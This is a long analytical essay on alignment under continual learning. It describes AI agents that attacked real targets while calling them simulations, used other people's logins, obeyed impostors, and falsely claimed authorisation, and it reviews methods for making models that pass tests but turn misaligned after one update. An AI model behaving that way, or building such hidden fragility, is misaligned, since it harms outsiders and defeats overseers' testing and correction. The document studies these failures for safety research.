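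Misalignment caused by training on insecure code is less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original study's headline questions, which its researchers had picked for their interesting results, gave a misalignment rate of 20%, while a set of 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained two versions of each of 12 open models, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and compared them. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned from the insecure code in both of their runs.

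In those experiments, models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. A developer can stop an ordinary fine-tuning run, but a system that learns in service has no last step. It might go on adjusting to a task it has already mastered, which is the condition in which Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment appear. (Live data keep changing, so the comparison is loose.)

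Dubiński and colleagues studied mixtures of good and bad data, which are probably closer to the data a system receives in use. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for poisoned fish dishes and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

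Training on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The researchers call this conditional misalignment. An office assistant that had learned bad habits from one supplier's invoices might behave well until something in its context resembled those invoices.

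Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three explanations: training strengthens a bad character that the model could already play, the model infers an intention behind the data, or the cause lies in the training process. The first would make this a change of role, while the second could change the model's picture of what its developers want. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle and depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

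### Hair-trigger alignment

A tester who happens on the right prompt can see conditional misalignment. But *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, ICML 2026) shows that a model can answer every prompt acceptably and still become misaligned after one further update.

They begin with a set O of undesirable pairs (x, y), where x is a request and y an answer that the model should never give. A model f with weights θ is statically aligned if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. Now let the model learn from a set of examples V by one step of gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce an error L:

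θ₊ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

The model is robustly aligned for V if it still gives none of the forbidden answers after this step, for every step size α ≥ 0.

Their first theorem is that static alignment does not imply robust alignment, and that no black-box evaluation (one that uses only inputs and outputs) can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited questions. The theorem holds for any non-empty O and V, under what they describe as mild non-degeneracy conditions.

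Different weights can compute the same function, and the proof relies on this. Bakman and colleagues take a network that gives acceptable answers and write its last layer as a product of two matrices, W₂W₁. They then replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix. A and A⁻¹ cancel out, so every answer stays the same, but a training step now has a different effect.

Two networks that give the same output can change differently after a gradient step. In a network with two layers and one weight in each, an input of 1 gives an output of w₂ × w₁. The output is 1 if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and also if w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the other, so suppose it subtracts 0.01 times the other weight. In the first network, both weights become 0.99 and the output drops to about 0.98. In the second, w₁ becomes 9.999 and w₂ becomes 0.1 − 0.1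 = 0, so the output drops to 0.

With full matrices, A can also steer the change, and Bakman and colleagues choose A so that the updated network gives a particular forbidden answer. This requires more hidden parameters than the network needs for its normal answers. According to their second theorem, the number of forbidden answers hidden in this way can grow without limit, in proportion to the number of hidden parameters.

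Both results depend on a strict definition of robustness, which requires the model to hold up after update steps of any size, including ones large enough to destroy its abilities. Bakman and colleagues reply that a large step may make a model less useful but shouldn't teach it answers it previously avoided. The impossibility result also applies only to testers without access to the model's weights. Someone with the weights could copy the model, update the copy and test it again.

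To show that real language models can behave like this, the researchers built some. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B with a loss that has two parts:

loss = L(θ; good answers) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; benign data); bad answers)

The first part rewards the model for behaving well with its current weights. The second rewards it for behaving badly with the weights it would have after one step of size η on benign data. The benign data were 32 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The table shows Llama's results, as percentages, before and after one update on different data. "Fragile" means the model with the special training.

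| Model and test | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly (other instructions) | After GSM8K (maths problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: safe replies to harmful requests | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Fragile: safe replies to harmful requests | 95.4 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Ordinary: correct trivia answers | 58.8 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 57.8 |
| Fragile: correct trivia answers | 54.9 | 6.2 | 52.6 | 54.9 |
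| Ordinary: "forgotten" private facts recovered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fragile: "forgotten" private facts recovered | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Mistral's share of safe replies similarly fell from 94.8% to 4.4% after the Alpaca update. The method worked at step sizes of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ but failed at 10⁻⁵, because the models already did badly on the tests before the update and hardly changed after it.

The last column shows that testing a copy can mislead. After an update on maths problems, the fragile Llama would have looked almost as safe as before. The trial data need to resemble what the system will later learn from, which nobody knows in advance when a system learns from its users.

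Bakman and colleagues say that the capacity to hide bad behaviour grows with model scale, but they tested only one model, with 3 billion parameters. They attached adapters (small sets of extra trainable weights) of increasing size to it and counted how many random sequences the model could keep hidden before an update and reproduce after it. The number rose roughly in line with the adapter's size. This supports the second theorem but doesn't show that a frontier model hides more than a small one.

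A proof that such models exist does not show that ordinary models are like them. In these experiments, the same updates barely changed the ordinary models, though there were only two and each received a single step. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether normal training produces such extreme fragility. They consider milder forms more likely, such as misalignment after many benign updates, and cite earlier research in which overfitting a model on as few as ten benign samples was enough to defeat its safeguards.

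The constructed models matter most when someone could have built one deliberately. A company might download an open model from a supplier it has no reason to distrust, find that the model passes every test, and let it learn from customers.

### Regular character training

The main proposed remedy for weights that keep changing is to keep training the model's character as well. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a three-stage version in which researchers write a constitution describing the character, train the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and then train it on synthetic introspective text.

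*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could give a continually learning model a small amount of character training every day before redeploying it. The essay presents this as a possibility and reports no test. It bases the daily cycle on a protocol it cites as Jackson et al. (2026), apparently Cursor's account of Composer. Jackson and colleagues do not describe any character training in that account.

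The indirect evidence is mixed. Dubiński and colleagues took models that had learned from insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models then passed when asked the standard questions, but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code. Daily training of this kind might therefore make a model look repaired on the questions developers usually ask.

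*An Emergent Mirage* comes closer to the proposed routine because its experiments alternated harmful and good training. At first, a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in response length. With that difference removed, the models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. Good training could reverse the misalignment, but it did not protect a model from the next round of harmful training.

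Small daily doses of character training may also have too little effect. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Gemma began to improve only after more than about 2 million tokens of character training, and the results on Qwen were weaker. At 100,000 tokens a day, a model would need about 20 days to receive that much training, and it would help only if the effects of the doses add up and the day's other updates don't erase them.

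Good initial alignment does not guarantee that a model will resist becoming misaligned during later training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models with the best initial alignment deteriorated most when trained on insecure code, though they caution that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports on a study that varied the data used in a model's original training. Narrow fine-tuning produced misalignment under all four conditions, including the one that started with the least misalignment.

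*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* accordingly lists character training that resists later fine-tuning among the advances still needed. It also recommends keeping as much learning as possible in readable text and making sure people can reverse updates. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that a system could delay each update until a monitor approves the output the system would learn from. This would help against openly harmful outputs, but a monitor would probably approve Ruth's smooth drafts because each looks like an acceptable letter.

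Character training has the same problem, because it relies on a written constitution and updates can change how the assistant interprets the words. If updates have taught the assistant that serving Ruth means writing what she will accept, it could read "serve the user" every day and see no conflict with its behavior. The training would need examples in which the most helpful reply is one that the user rejects.

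## What changed in each case: beliefs, roles or the goals themselves

In most of the six cases, the wording of the goal stayed the same while the agent's behaviour under it changed. An assistant that has learned to write whatever Ruth will accept can still recite "serve the user", and Ash could have recited "serve the owner" while it took orders from an impostor. The table compares the six cases, roughly in order of how long the change can last.

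| Case | Goal affected | Channel | What moved | How long it lasts | Whether correction restored the old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real companies taken for simulated ones | Avoid harm to outsiders | Context | Picture: whether targets were real, and whether they had agreed to an attack | One run | Often, once the model accepted it; in AISI's replication, Mythos 5 attacked as often as before |
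| Long conversations | None assigned; judgements of what is true or harmful | Context | Mostly the role | One conversation | In part, after a self-critical exchange that supplied no facts |
| Trading agents | Maximise profit, or minimise emissions | Context, including another agent's record | Presence of the goal, which stopped guiding trades | One run, or longer if another agent takes over the record | Nobody tried it with facts; a question about its goal reminded GPT-4o |
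| Mistaken owners | Serve the owner | Context, then the agent's own files | Picture: who was writing | As long as the altered files stay in place | Not tested on Ash; in another experiment, naming each login's owner almost ended misuse |
| Notes and conclusions | Do what the user wants | Persistent memory | Picture of the user's wishes; perhaps the criterion for good service | Across sessions, until somebody corrects the note | In part: the user's own words helped one model a great deal and another not at all |
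| Updated weights | Serve the user, avoid harm | Weights | Unknown | Until a later update reverses it | Nobody tried it with facts |

How long a change lasts is weak evidence of what kind of change it is. Mistaken beliefs caused trouble both within a single run and in notes that persist across many runs. The last column is the weakest part of the comparison, because only the security incidents got anything close to a full correction test.

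### Only the beliefs change

The simplest explanation is that the goals did not change. An agent learns something about its situation, or gets something wrong, and the same goal then leads it to a different person or server. Two results fit this explanation very well. Anthropic's research model stopped in every trial in which its reasoning began by stating that the company was real, and agents almost entirely stopped misusing other people's logins once a neutral note named the owners.

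This explanation can also cover cases where the criterion seems to have changed, if it borrows from semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and seas has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have shared every thought and feeling, yet the Earth speaker's word "water" referred to H₂O and his double's referred to XYZ.

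Putnam explains this by how people define such words. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that other things count as water if they are the same liquid as most of what the community has called water. Finding out whether another sample qualifies may take a great deal of research. An English speaker of 1750 might have wrongly called a glass of XYZ "water", while a speaker of 1850 would have known it was not water. According to Putnam, the meaning of the word did not change between those dates, and people only lost a false belief about what it applied to.

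Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extends the point from chemistry to social convention. A patient who knows a good deal about his arthritis tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, and the patient gives up his claim. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same history and sensations, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for ailments outside the joints. There he makes no mistake, because the word means something else. The community's usage determines what he is talking about, even when his own usage differs from it.

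Suppose the office assistant starts to count the supplier as its "user". On Burge's view, "user" in its instructions still means what Ruth and other English speakers mean by it, so the assistant has misapplied the word. By this standard, most of the reference shifts described so far are misapplications. They are changes in whom an agent *treats* as covered by its goal, while Putnam and Burge are concerned with whom the word actually applies to. For example, Ash treated an impostor as its owner, but "owner" referred to Chris throughout.

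Burge's doctor also suggests an addition to the correction test. The patient knew where his pain was but had a faulty working rule for applying "arthritis", and he was willing to defer to people who knew the definition. If the assistant accepts that the man is a supplier and still serves him, a tester could tell it what its operator means by "user". If it then returns to Ruth, it had the wrong working rule but was still trying to follow the operator's. If it understands the definition and keeps serving the supplier, its goal no longer depends on what the people who set it meant. In the closest thing to such a test, GPT-5-mini kept fully to its goal in the trading simulation only when the prompt explained that "budget" included money already invested.

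Beliefs can explain any behavior if one is free to invent another belief. If an agent attacks a company that it knows to be real and unwilling, one could say that it believes harm to such companies doesn't matter. That "belief" functions as a criterion, and no fact about the company would correct it. The explanation is testable only if we limit it to beliefs that somebody could check. It then explains the mistaken owners and much of what happened in the security incidents, but not the runs in which Mythos 5 said that real people would be harmed and attacked them anyway.

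### The model plays a role

Another explanation is that the model's context suggests a character with its own goals. Under this explanation, different goals appear when the context later suggests a different character, not because the model changed its mind.

Lampinen and colleagues take this account of role play from a 2023 *Nature* article by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds. (Murray Shanahan is an author of both papers, so the later one isn't an independent endorsement.) They prefer it to the more human-like interpretation that the model's "beliefs" changed, and suggest that role play may also explain the changes of opinion that Geng and colleagues recorded.

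The idea also applies outside conversations. A trading agent that inherits a record of drift from the fund's policy may be continuing in the role of a manager who has abandoned that policy. Roles could also explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the copies that judged its evidence. The copies, which judged most of the outputs real, had the role of an assessor, while the original had the role of an attacker in an exercise. Anthropic read the gap as a sign of biased reasoning. Both explanations could be true, since an attacker in a story would have a motive to believe that the target was fake.

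Role play is hard to test by asking questions, because a question can change the role. Lampinen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. If someone asks an agent in the middle of an attack, "Could this affect real people?", it may answer as a careful assistant and then go back to being an attacker.

The helpful assistant that developers train is arguably a role too, so saying that a model is playing a role doesn't distinguish a failure from normal behavior. It is more useful to ask how easily text in the model's context can displace the assistant role. The role explanation also fits less well when training has changed the model's weights. If training strengthens a character until it appears in almost any context, the character no longer depends on a cue, and there is little practical difference between a role and the model's own tendencies.

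### The criterion itself moves

The evidence for a changed criterion is mostly indirect. The best example is the simulated customer-service agent that began granting refunds for high ratings. Opus 4.7's harsh marking of sound arguments is a less clear example. Nobody has yet shown a case in which an agent accepts all the relevant facts, isn't playing a role, and still applies its goal to something new because its criterion has changed.

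Under externalism, misusing a word doesn't by itself give it a new meaning, but its reference can change if the speaker's surroundings change for long enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes slow switching, a thought experiment that Burge introduced in 1988. Someone secretly moves a man called Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep. At first, his word "water" still refers to H₂O, so he is mistaken whenever he uses it for the XYZ that comes out of the tap. After he has used the word for long enough around XYZ and with people who mean XYZ by it, he comes to mean XYZ too, without ever noticing the change.

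Externalists usually hold that a quick switch of surroundings does not change what someone's words refer to. This suggests a difference between the earliest and latest rows of the table. An agent that encounters a real server during one run is like Oscar on his first morning, and if it calls the server simulated, it is wrong. If the agent has no memory, every session begins from the same weights, as though Oscar went home each night. Slow switching seems a serious possibility only when persistent notes or weight updates let the effects of new surroundings accumulate.

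In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose a principle that suggests when the switch would happen. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) reports that, under this principle, a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training, regardless of what the system believes about the object and even if the information is false.

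Suppose Ruth's firm copies her assistant, with its 400 notes about her, to another accountant named Ruth, and nobody tells the assistant. It writes 10 notes a week about its new user. The second Ruth becomes the larger source of its notes after 40 weeks if it keeps them all, or after 20 if it keeps only the latest 400. Until then, "Ruth" in its goal refers to the first woman, so the assistant is serving the wrong person. After that, the name refers to the second Ruth and the assistant is serving the right person, though its behavior may not have changed.

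Counting notes is a crude measure of dominance. Cappelen and Dever's principle also concerns training, so it applies more directly to updated weights than to notes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the principle handles common names badly. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model associates with "Muhammad", the principle implies that the model refers to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score.

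Because of slow switching, an agent's internal state may not determine what its goals refer to. Putnam's two speakers have the same thoughts and feelings but refer to different liquids. Likewise, two assistants could have the same weights, context and memory but serve different people named Ruth. Even a complete record of z, the internal state that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe, would then not show which Ruth the goal refers to. One would also need to know where that state came from.

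### Whether an agent could notice the shift

The same consequence worries philosophers about people. Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, argues that if a thought's content depends on its relations to other things, people could not know their own minds. The argument considers three ways of knowing what one thinks. A course handout, *Boghossian's argument that self-knowledge can be justified by neither inference nor introspection* (2004), explains why the first two fail:

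- Inferring what one thinks from another belief requires knowing that one holds that other belief, which raises the same question again.
- Looking inward could reveal only a thought's intrinsic features, and reference isn't one of them. Looking at a coin likewise doesn't directly show what it is worth, and people have to infer this from what they know about money.

That leaves knowledge based on no evidence, which is roughly Burge's position. He points to judgements that make themselves true, such as "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." To make the judgement, Oscar has to think the thought, so he can't be wrong about having it. But he can be right in this way before and after the switch without being able to tell that the thought has changed. An agent that reports "my goal is to serve Ruth" could be right in the same way in its first week and its sixtieth, because "Ruth"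 in the report refers to whoever the goal refers to at the time.

Another of Boghossian's arguments starts from the premise that if Oscar forgets nothing, he should know later whatever he knew earlier. After the switch, Oscar has forgotten nothing, but he can't know that he once had thoughts about H₂O, because his word "water" now refers to something else. Boghossian concludes that he never knew. Some philosophers reject the premise about memory, and an agent's notes illustrate a possible reason. The assistant could still have every word it wrote about the first Ruth, but read those words as being about somebody else.

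A shift in what a name refers to could lead to ordinary mistakes in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* discusses the worry that Burge's self-verifying judgements don't protect Oscar from simple logical errors. Suppose an old note records that Ruth approved payments to a builder, and a different Ruth now mentions the builder's invoice. The assistant concludes that this second Ruth has already approved the payment. Each sentence looks fine, but "Ruth" refers to one person in the note and another in the conclusion.

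*Deference and Self-Knowledge* reports that many philosophers think slow switches rarely or never happen to people, while others think they are fairly common. Some real words could cause them. "Chicory" and "endive" swap their references between British and American English, so an American who moves to London could end up talking about a different salad leaf without knowing it. People are moved unawares to a duplicate world only in science fiction, but this is routine for agents, since operators copy them, reassign their accounts and move them from test systems to live ones.

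### No goal definite enough to shift

All the explanations so far assume that the agent has a goal that refers to something. A sceptic can reply that a language model has only dispositions, which vary with the context, and that observers attribute the goal to it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer a philosophical basis for this scepticism, although they write about meaning and do not discuss agents' goals. In their example, a woman sees an object in a window, believes it is a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". If the object is sports equipment, she has said something false, even if everyone else takes her to mean the equipment, because her intention determines what she said. They argue that the same holds for every expression, since any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages and something has to settle which one the speaker is using.

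In their view, language models lack the necessary intentions because of how they work. A model receives numbered fragments of text that often don't match words. The same kind of network can process protein data or brain scans, and nothing in its processing identifies the numbers as language. The model learns to predict the next fragment. Its output therefore means nothing by itself, and readers give it an "ersatz" meaning, as they might to an ant's trail that happened to look like writing. If so, "user" in an agent's plan refers to nobody, so its reference cannot shift.

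*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses the same ants example to argue the opposite, that a language model's words can refer. A student named Luke reads one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel. Luke still refers to Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A language model gets its words from the same community, so they have the same history whether or not the model can trace it.

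Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community and whether it intends, even implicitly, to use words as others do. They also set aside the separate question of whether the model itself refers to anything. A goal seems to belong to the system rather than to its words, so their argument, even if it succeeds, covers only part of what a reference shift requires.

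Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word requires an intention to keep its reference. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who says that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark hasn't borrowed it. This demand is reasonable, but some of their claims about models are too strong. They say that "bat" gets the same vector whatever it means, which is true only of the word's initial encoding. Later layers adjust the vector to the context, as Park's experiment showed when "apple" moved away from "orange". They also imagine a community whose language looks exactly like English but has different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, which they take as evidence that models aren't sensitive to meaning. An externalist could accept the example without drawing that conclusion, because, as in the Twin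 Earth thought experiment, reference can differ even when everything internal is the same.

The behaviour in the table is better evidence for the sceptic's view. Opus 4.7 usually claimed authorisation when researchers asked, but it almost never raised the subject itself and withdrew the claim when asked a follow-up question. It is hard to tell from this whether it believed it was authorised. Models' stated opinions and their choice of tools also changed at different rates after debates.

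Some vagueness is normal, however. Putnam calls the idea of a definite extension a severe idealisation, since many things are neither clearly trees nor clearly something else. In a similar case from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Oscar has no community to tell him whether an overstuffed armchair is a sofa. One response is that he still has a concept, but it is vague about such chairs. Mandelkern and Linzen add that models learn from many communities at once, which probably makes their reference less determinate than a person's, though people have the same problem on a smaller scale.

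An assistant's goal could therefore be definite in familiar cases and undefined elsewhere. This probably describes Mira best, since it may never have had to choose between serving its owner and serving the speaker until a visitor wrote to it.

The strongest reply to the sceptic is that attributing goals helps to predict what agents do. Someone who believed that the agents were trying to use the right person's account, but that they didn't know which login belonged to whom, would have predicted that giving them the owners' names would help, and it did. A list of dispositions could include this result afterwards but gives no reason to expect it.

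### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about the assistant that has begun to treat a supplier as its user. In the table, "new criterion" means that the assistant now considers anyone who regularly gives it work to be a user.

| Trial | Only beliefs changed | Role | New criterion | No definite goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant accepts proof that he is a supplier | It stops treating him as the user | It stops if the character would | It continues | The result depends on the wording |
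| A second supplier, whom it identifies correctly, starts giving it regular work | It doesn't treat him as the user | It does so if the text gives him the same part | It treats him as the user too | There is no stable pattern |
| A tester retells the same history in the flat style of a log | Nothing changes | Behaviour changes with the style | Nothing changes | Behaviour may change in any direction |

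The trial with the second supplier is the most informative, because a false belief about one man shouldn't extend to another. It also avoids the main weakness of the correction test, since the tester doesn't have to say anything that sounds like a warning. None of the experiments in the six cases included such a trial.

Mythos 5 became more willing to admit that real harm was possible just after the system summarised its context. If the facts stayed the same, this is some evidence against a pure change of belief. But the summary may have dropped some of the model's arguments that the situation was a simulation. Those arguments were part of its evidence, so losing them could have changed its beliefs.

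The trading agents fit none of the columns well, because several could state their goal correctly while holding the wrong stocks. Role play is the closest fit. But if the goal had too little influence on the next trade, a reminder would be a better test than any of the three trials above.

### Where the choice makes no difference to safety

Fifteen real systems ran Mythos 5's package, and they would have run it whether the model was mistaken, playing a role or indifferent to the harm. Agents would be just as dangerous if their words meant nothing, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude, because a mail server would still deliver a client list to whatever address the agent supplied.

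Protections outside the model also work the same way whichever explanation is correct. A program that checks user IDs before allowing a file transfer stops both an agent that misidentifies its owner and an agent that has decided to serve someone else. In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, it had run the models without the filters and monitoring it uses with its public models. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. It did not report testing this claim, but if it is right, the safeguards would have blocked the attacks under any of the four explanations.

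Which explanation is correct matters more when somebody has to repair the agent. If the assistant has a false belief about one supplier, Ruth can correct it by telling the assistant who he is, and she can expect it to keep treating other suppliers properly. If its criterion has changed, telling it who he is still leaves every other regular correspondent with access to her files. If it was playing a role, it may behave perfectly as soon as she asks what happened, and she could easily think she had fixed it.

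## How long a safety verdict given at release can hold

Ruth finds out about a fault in her assistant after it has begun to behave differently. Its testers had to judge before release how it would behave in situations that did not exist yet. There is a good argument that they could make that judgment once and for all if the weights stay frozen.

### The case for testing once

A model with frozen weights is a fixed function that maps text to a probability distribution over possible outputs. We can write this distribution as p(· | θ, c, m, x), where θ is the weights, c the context, m the stored memory and x the new request. After release, c and m change all the time but θ does not. A memory file is just more input, and testers can give the model any input they like before release. A verdict on θ could therefore cover every state the system will ever be in and never expire.

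The cases partly support this. In five of the six, the weights stayed the same, so whatever went wrong was already a property of the released model. When Anthropic replayed its transcripts, the same models often attacked again from the same point. A tester who had thought of the right text could have found these failures before release.

The assistant's memory could contain too many different texts to test them all before release. Suppose it holds twenty independent yes-or-no facts about Ruth's firm, such as whether a certain supplier may see the client list. These facts can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, so testing 10,000 different combinations would cover less than 1% of them. A real memory holds far more than twenty facts.

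Whether 10,000 tests are enough depends on how many facts a failure requires. If the assistant leaks the list whenever three particular facts hold, one combination in eight meets the condition, and random tests would trigger the leak about 1,250 times. If the failure requires ten particular facts, they would trigger it about ten times. If it requires all twenty, they have less than a 1% chance of triggering it at all. The verdict therefore depends on the assistant behaving similarly under combinations that differ in only a few facts.

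Failures can also remain after a clean result. If 10,000 random tests find no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of the combinations fail, but that could still be roughly 300 in a million. The average risk is tiny, but one user's assistant may stay in a failing state for months, and an attacker would deliberately look for such a state.

An agent can behave differently in similar situations. One line about the host was enough to stop Mythos 5's original upload, and adding the owners' names to a note almost ended the misuse of logins. Testers can easily find failures that depend on a single fact, but only if they think to vary that fact. Anthropic's tests before release included no exercise like the ones that went wrong, so running more of the same tests would not have helped.

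The defence fails if the weights change, because two models that give identical answers today can respond very differently to the same update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's safety training and its abilities share weights. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn, so an update could overwrite the training that made a model refuse harmful requests.

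### Why months of memory are hard to imitate

Testers could fill an agent's memory with invented notes before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that this would make audits more expensive. Automated tools can already test a model in thousands of scenarios, but each scenario would need a memory that looks as if it came from months of work.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a more basic problem. Even if a developer can generate synthetic memories as large as real ones, it may be unable to reproduce the long chain of causes behind a real one. Each note in a real memory affects what the agent does next, and that affects which notes it writes and keeps.

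Suppose an assistant tidies its notes every month. Each time, it keeps 90% of the notes with instructions to go ahead, because it uses them often, and 70% of those with instructions to check first. If it starts with equal numbers and adds no more, the go-ahead notes outnumber the check-first notes by about 20 to 1 after a year, since 0.9¹² / 0.7¹² is about 20. A tester who wrote a year's worth of notes at once, half of each kind, would be testing a very different memory from the one the assistant would have after a year of use.

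Redwood Research is mainly concerned with agents that deliberately pass harmful values to later sessions. It calls this possibility speculative because nobody has seen a clear example. Careless notes can accumulate in the same way, so the argument about history doesn't depend on agents doing this deliberately.

### Testing how a system changes

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose to evaluate the path a learning system takes, as well as the version at its starting point. Given an input x, a system in state z draws its output y from p(· | z, x). The environment then responds with some feedback r, and the system updates its state. If we call the update rule U, the next state is

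z′ = U(z, x, y, r)

A test at release measures p for only one value of z. But y affects how people respond, which affects the next x and r, so two copies of the same system can end up in very different states.

Ideally, testers would examine a system after every update, but there would be too many versions to test. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2026) imagines each Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

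Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore set two more modest goals. One is to map which kinds of behaviour a system can reach and how likely it is to reach them, both in ordinary use and under attack. The other is to forecast which of these behaviours a particular copy is moving towards.

To build the map, they suggest test environments in which a system learns over many sessions. Evaluators might write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose what to explore. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off the system's learning, so that it doesn't learn from the tests, and measure its capabilities and propensities.

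The recorded paths would then serve as training data for a monitor. Each example would consist of a state, the interactions that followed and the behaviour that evaluators later measured. After release, the monitor would predict how a copy's behaviour will change, give a confidence level for the prediction, and raise an alarm when the copy becomes hard to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Bigelow and colleagues' formula as an early example of such prediction for in-context learning. A monitor that had learned the curve such a formula describes could predict a sudden change that a short test would miss.

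These measurements alone could miss a reference shift, because it can leave every measured propensity unchanged. At each pause, evaluators could also give the agent requests from several people and record whose requests it carries out. A test environment suits this because the evaluators created the people in it and know who each one is. They could also run the correction test on a copy of the agent at every pause, which is rarely possible in real use.

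The proposal is still largely a plan, and Pacchiardi and colleagues describe existing tests of learning systems as narrow. Newer tests mostly measure ability. For example, *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents a benchmark that checks whether a model's improvement from experience lasts when the environment changes.

### Two obstacles to forecasting

A forecast assumes that small differences in a system's state or inputs lead to small differences in its later behaviour. Chaotic systems violate this assumption. If two copies start a small distance d₀ apart, the distance after t steps grows roughly as

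d(t) = d₀ e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which the copies separate. If a forecast becomes useless once the distance reaches D, it remains useful for

T = (1/λ) ln(D / d₀)

steps. Suppose the distance doubles every session, the evaluators can measure a state to within 0.001, and the forecast fails at 0.1. It then lasts between six and seven sessions. If they measured the state a thousand times more precisely, they would gain only ten more. This is why long-range weather forecasts fail even though meteorologists understand the equations well.

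Pacchiardi and colleagues consider chaos plausible at all three levels of continual learning, but they argue largely by analogy. The cases in this report don't settle the question either. Doug and Mira, which ran on the same model, responded differently to the same requests, but chance could explain that, and nobody measured whether small differences grew exponentially.

The other obstacle is that a system may settle into any of several stable patterns, called attractors. The states that lead to an attractor form its basin. A hundred test runs might all end in good behaviour because they all began in the same basin, and they would not show what happens when the system starts in a different one. The simulated customer-service agent may be an example. A test that ended at round 50 would have found it stable, but its safety later collapsed after one highly rated refund.

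Tests before release can easily miss a bad pattern that an assistant rarely settles into. If one ordinary path in a thousand leads to the pattern, a hundred independent test runs have about a 90% chance of never showing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 3,000 runs. Among 50,000 users, about 50 would have an assistant that had settled into it.

Evaluators can demonstrate chaos with one pair of diverging runs and reveal another attractor with one unexpected run, but to rule out either, they would have to know something about every possible state. An attacker makes both problems worse by looking for inputs that cause them. Randomness can help a system escape a bad pattern, but users can strengthen the pattern by rewarding behaviour that fits it.

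### Designs that are easier to predict

Developers could reduce these problems by choosing how a system learns. One option that Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend is a contractive update rule, which brings different states closer together. For the same inputs, any two states z₁ and z₂ satisfy

‖U(z₁) − U(z₂)‖ ≤ k ‖z₁ − z₂‖, with k below 1

With k = 0.9, any initial difference shrinks to less than a tenth of its original size after 22 updates. Small errors in measuring the state therefore fade, and copies that receive the same inputs converge even if they started in different states.

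A contractive rule also makes the system forget earlier instructions. If Ruth told one assistant in March to keep her client list inside the firm but never told another, and both receive the same messages from then on, the rule gradually erases the difference between them. By June, they may treat the list in the same way. To prevent this, a designer would have to exempt some instructions from the rule, and the guarantee would no longer cover those instructions.

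Developers could also choose what motivates the system's learning. Curiosity would lead it to states that testers might otherwise never see, but would make it more sensitive to small differences. A drive to avoid surprises would make it steadier, but it might get stuck. Developers could also stop the system from accumulating experience once forecasts become unreliable, or install a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses its learning when a monitor can no longer track it. These last two measures suit reference shifts best because they work even if nobody knows why the system has changed.

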